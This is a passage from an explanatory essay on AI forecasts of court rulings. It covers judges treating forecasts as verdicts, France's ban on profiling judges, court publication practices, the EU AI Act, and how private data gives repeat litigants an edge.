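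However, predictable law has important advantages. Legal philosophers such as H. L. A. Hart, Lon Fuller and Joseph Raz held that law can guide people only if they can know what it requires. If the chain learns in advance that cancelling an order would make it liable, it may keep the order and avoid a dispute. Forecasts can also discourage hopeless claims and leave judges more time for hard ones. Stiglitz therefore thinks that the best amount of predictability is somewhere between none and complete. He adds that the loop may partly correct itself. If a lack of new rulings makes forecasts worse, more parties will misjudge their chances and go to trial, which will produce new rulings.

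Alexander suggests training models more heavily on unusual claims that succeeded, so that they don't dismiss every new argument. This could improve forecasts for such claims, but if developers overdo it, the model will give 30% to claims that win 15% of the time, and clients will pay for trials they should have avoided. Reporting how old the evidence is would be more honest. A lawyer who reads "15%, with no ruling on this question for six years" knows the figure may be out of date. Alexander also proposes that law firms never reject a client on a forecast alone, and that government agencies bring the kinds of cases private lawyers have stopped taking.

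### Judges who turn a forecast into a verdict

Forecasts can also influence judges. According to Stiglitz, Chief Justice Roberts worried in March 2026 that ruling against a confident algorithm might take "a great deal of courage". Casey and Niblett, in *Problems with Probability*, consider what would happen if judges found a defendant liable whenever a model put the chance of liability above 50%.

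The rule seems natural because civil courts already use it for facts. Suppose a blurred photograph gives an 80% chance that a particular car caused an accident. Either it did or it didn't, and treating 80% as proof keeps mistakes to a minimum. Casey and Niblett compare this to guessing the colours of balls from an urn with 80 black balls and 20 white ones. Someone who always guesses black is right 80 times. Someone who guesses black 80 times and white 20 times is right only 64 + 4 = 68 times on average. (Casey and Niblett give this total as 72, which seems to be a slip.)

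A forecast of a ruling is different, because there may be no hidden right answer. An 80% chance of liability means judges would hold the defendant liable in 80 of 100 such cases. The other 20 rulings may reflect differences between judges, or details left out of the model. If judges follow the 50% rule, they hold all 100 defendants liable.

The effect on settlements is just as large. The table applies the rule to the supplier's $100,000 claim, assuming both sides know the forecast and have equal costs and bargaining power.

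| Forecast | Settlement today | Settlement under the 50% rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $20,000 | $0 |
| 49% | $49,000 | $0 |
| 51% | $51,000 | $100,000 |
| 80% | $80,000 | $100,000 |

Two almost identical suppliers, with forecasts of 49% and 51%, now settle for amounts that differ by $2,000. Under the rule, the difference would be $100,000, so both sides would have a much stronger reason to influence the model. A company that expected a 49% forecast could stop taking precautions, while one that expected 51% would take every precaution that cost less than the full award.

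Casey and Niblett expect litigants to fight over which model the court should use, and such fights could prevent settlements. Suppose one model gives the supplier a 51% chance of winning and another gives it 49%, and each side expects the court to choose the model that favours it. The two sides hardly disagree about the law, but the supplier expects to win $100,000 and the chain expects to pay nothing. With legal costs of $15,000 each, the supplier will accept no less than $85,000 and the chain will pay no more than $15,000.

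The rule would also let forecasts change the case law they are based on. A model trained on the new rulings, in which suppliers with 51% claims always win, would forecast 100% for them. A slight majority in the old rulings would have become a firm rule without any judge giving reasons for it.

Casey and Niblett discuss three other ways to turn forecasts into rulings. A court could award the claim's expected value, so a $100,000 claim with an 80% chance of success would receive $80,000. Settlements would stay roughly the same, but even a defendant with a 2% chance of losing would have to pay something. A court could instead choose 80% of the defendants who have an 80% chance of losing at random and hold them fully liable. This would also preserve settlements, but it would treat identical cases differently. Or a court could use the forecast to decide cases only when it is below 5% or above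 95%, and leave the rest to judges.

The last option would do the least damage, but it might not save much time. Lera and colleagues' model rarely gave a win or a loss such a high probability, and many clear cases end without a contest. Courts with long backlogs would be tempted to widen the limits, which would bring back the problems of the 50% rule.

### France's ban on analysing judges

France tried to stop people from predicting how individual judges will act. A 2016 law had required courts to publish their rulings online for free. While parliament was working out the details, *Amendement n° 1425* (Terlier, Forteza and colleagues, 2018) proposed a restriction that became part of the justice reform law of 23 March 2019. It forbids reusing data on the identity of judges and court clerks with the purpose or effect of "evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting" their real or supposed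 professional practices. The penalty, taken from an existing offence of collecting personal data unfairly, is up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000.

Terlier and colleagues wanted to prevent rankings that label one judge as harsher than another, or as more inclined to side with women than with men. *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, a first-person account by pommedeterresautee, a developer who testified to an earlier government review, describes similar concerns in that review. These were that parties would use judges' records to choose a favourable court or to target individual judges, and that the public would come to think that rulings depend on the judge more than on the law. But one judges' union, the Syndicat de la magistrature, opposed removing names from rulings on the principle that judges should not hide.

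The ban does not cover other kinds of legal forecasting. The supplier may still use software that compares the facts of its case with earlier cases or calculates how often a particular court rules for suppliers. In a small court where one judge hears all the commercial cases, that rate comes close to a forecast of how the judge will rule.

The law also left judges' names in the published rulings, unless a judge could show a specific risk to safety or privacy. In May 2025 a judges' union, the Union syndicale des magistrats (2025), argued that people could still use the names to build statistical models of judges, despite the criminal penalty. A working group appointed by the justice minister agreed in its report, the Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport sur l’évolution de l’open data des décisions de justice* (2025), that judges' names should be removed from the free database, along with those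 of clerks, lawyers and companies. It cited, among other reasons, insults and threats against judges on social media. Under its proposal, legal publishers and technology companies could pay to license fuller versions, and the ban on profiling judges would remain.

In 2026, Article 10 of a criminal justice bill took up part of this plan. It would have removed the names of judges and clerks from published rulings and from copies given to third parties. A text from the Assemblée nationale describes the aim as preventing people from profiling court staff with generative AI. In June the deputies voted to delete the article. Houlié (2026), in *Amendement n° 6*, objected that removing names would make rulings harder to understand and case law harder to analyse. K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement n° 26*, appealed to the public interest in open data. The two chambers then had to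 negotiate, and their joint committee met on 8 July (Sénat, 2026).

### Courts that control what they reveal

Stiglitz prefers to let courts adjust how predictable they are by changing what they publish and when. His mildest proposal is for US federal appeals courts to adjust when they name the panel of judges, drawn from a larger group, that will hear a case. The parties can forecast much better once they know who is on the panel. The appeals court in Washington, D.C. names the panel about two months before the hearing and the Eighth Circuit about one month before, while the Fourth, Seventh and Federal Circuits wait until the morning of the hearing. A court can change this date without changing how its judges work.

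The Washington court hoped that announcing panels early would lead more parties to settle. This should work when each side is optimistic about which panel it will get. Suppose the supplier's case is on appeal, and the supplier would win 80% of the time before one panel and 20% before another. If the supplier expects the first panel and puts its chance of winning at 70%, while the chain expects the second and puts the supplier's chance at 30%, they are too far apart to settle. Once the first panel is announced, both sides agree on 80%, and an early announcement lets them settle before spending much on the appeal. But parties who already agree that the chance is 50% could have settled on that basis without knowing the panel. For them, an early announcement only makes the settlement amount depend on which panel is drawn.

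Stiglitz also proposes that courts issue unsigned opinions, because a model learns least about individual judges from these. It learns most when each judge writes a separate opinion, as the judges of the UK Supreme Court may do. Unlike changing the timing of announcements, unsigned opinions would also work for the US Supreme Court, where everyone knows in advance which justices will sit. But judges may decide differently when their names are not on the opinion. Stiglitz would still require full reasons, which many of the US Supreme Court's unsigned emergency orders lack.

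The most drastic step would be to stop publishing dissents. The Court of Justice of the European Union and France's highest administrative court already publish none, and Germany's constitutional court published none until 1971. Withholding dissents would remove the most useful data for models such as Stiglitz's, which learn from individual votes. The aim would be to keep the law open to change, but the step could make change harder, because the public would no longer see the losing arguments, which lawyers sometimes use to persuade a later court.

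### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act regulates the forecasts that judges use but mostly not those that litigants use. Annex III classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to help a court research or interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to a particular case. The same applies to similar systems used in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, when the result has legal effects for the parties. Systems for clerical work, such as removing names from rulings, are not high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. The Act's preamble states that a human must make the final decision.

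These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)). For systems listed in Annex III, they now start on 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

The Act discourages the practice that Casey and Niblett fear, because a judge who applied the 50% rule without thinking would hardly be making a human decision. But it doesn't specify how much weight a judge should give a forecast of 51%. The supplier's private forecast isn't high-risk under the Act merely because the supplier uses it to negotiate. A forecast that a court gave to both sides, as in Mexico City, would be harder to classify, because it would help the parties rather than the judge.

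### Who can still predict when courts hide data

Regular litigants keep what they already know when names are removed from public databases. An insurer has files on every claim it has fought, and local lawyers remember the judges they appear before. According to Alexander, the three largest US legal research companies have built private collections of court documents, which they protect with high fees and lawsuits. Even these collections are incomplete. When researchers checked how many summary-judgment opinions one Texas judge had issued in patent cases, the count ranged from 9 to 32 depending on the product. Engstrom and Gelbach expect large law firms to have a further advantage because they can build tools from their own data.

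Suppose half the judges in a court find for claimants 80% of the time in a certain kind of case, and the other half do so 20% of the time. Each claim is for $100,000, a trial costs each side $15,000, and both sides know which judge has the case. The table shows what an insurer pays, depending on who knows the judges' records.

| Who knows the records | Before a generous judge | Before a strict judge | Average |
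|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Both sides | $80,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Only the insurer | $50,000 | $35,000 | $42,500 |

Suppose only the insurer knows whether the judge is generous or strict. If the judge is generous, the insurer settles at the price an uninformed claimant considers fair. If the judge is strict, it refuses to pay more than $35,000, the least such a claimant will accept. On average the claimant loses $7,500. A claimant who suspects the insurer has such records could take a quick offer of $50,000 as a sign of a generous judge and ask for more, but that would be a guess.

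Hiding names therefore mostly limits strategic prediction to those with private data. The French working group's plan to sell fuller rulings to companies would make this worse, although the ban would still forbid those companies to profile judges. The ban is fairer in principle because, if the names come from published rulings, it applies to an insurer's private files as much as to a public website. In practice, though, the police can easily find a public ranking of judges but may never discover a spreadsheet inside a law firm.

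Unsigned opinions and unpublished dissents go further, because they hide individual votes from everyone outside the court. Lawyers who regularly appear there can still learn from the judges' questions. Early panel announcements reach both sides at once, but they are more useful to the side that knows more about the judges. Open records that both sides can analyse protect someone who goes to court once better than hidden records do, though they also expose judges to the rankings and threats that French lawmakers wanted to prevent.
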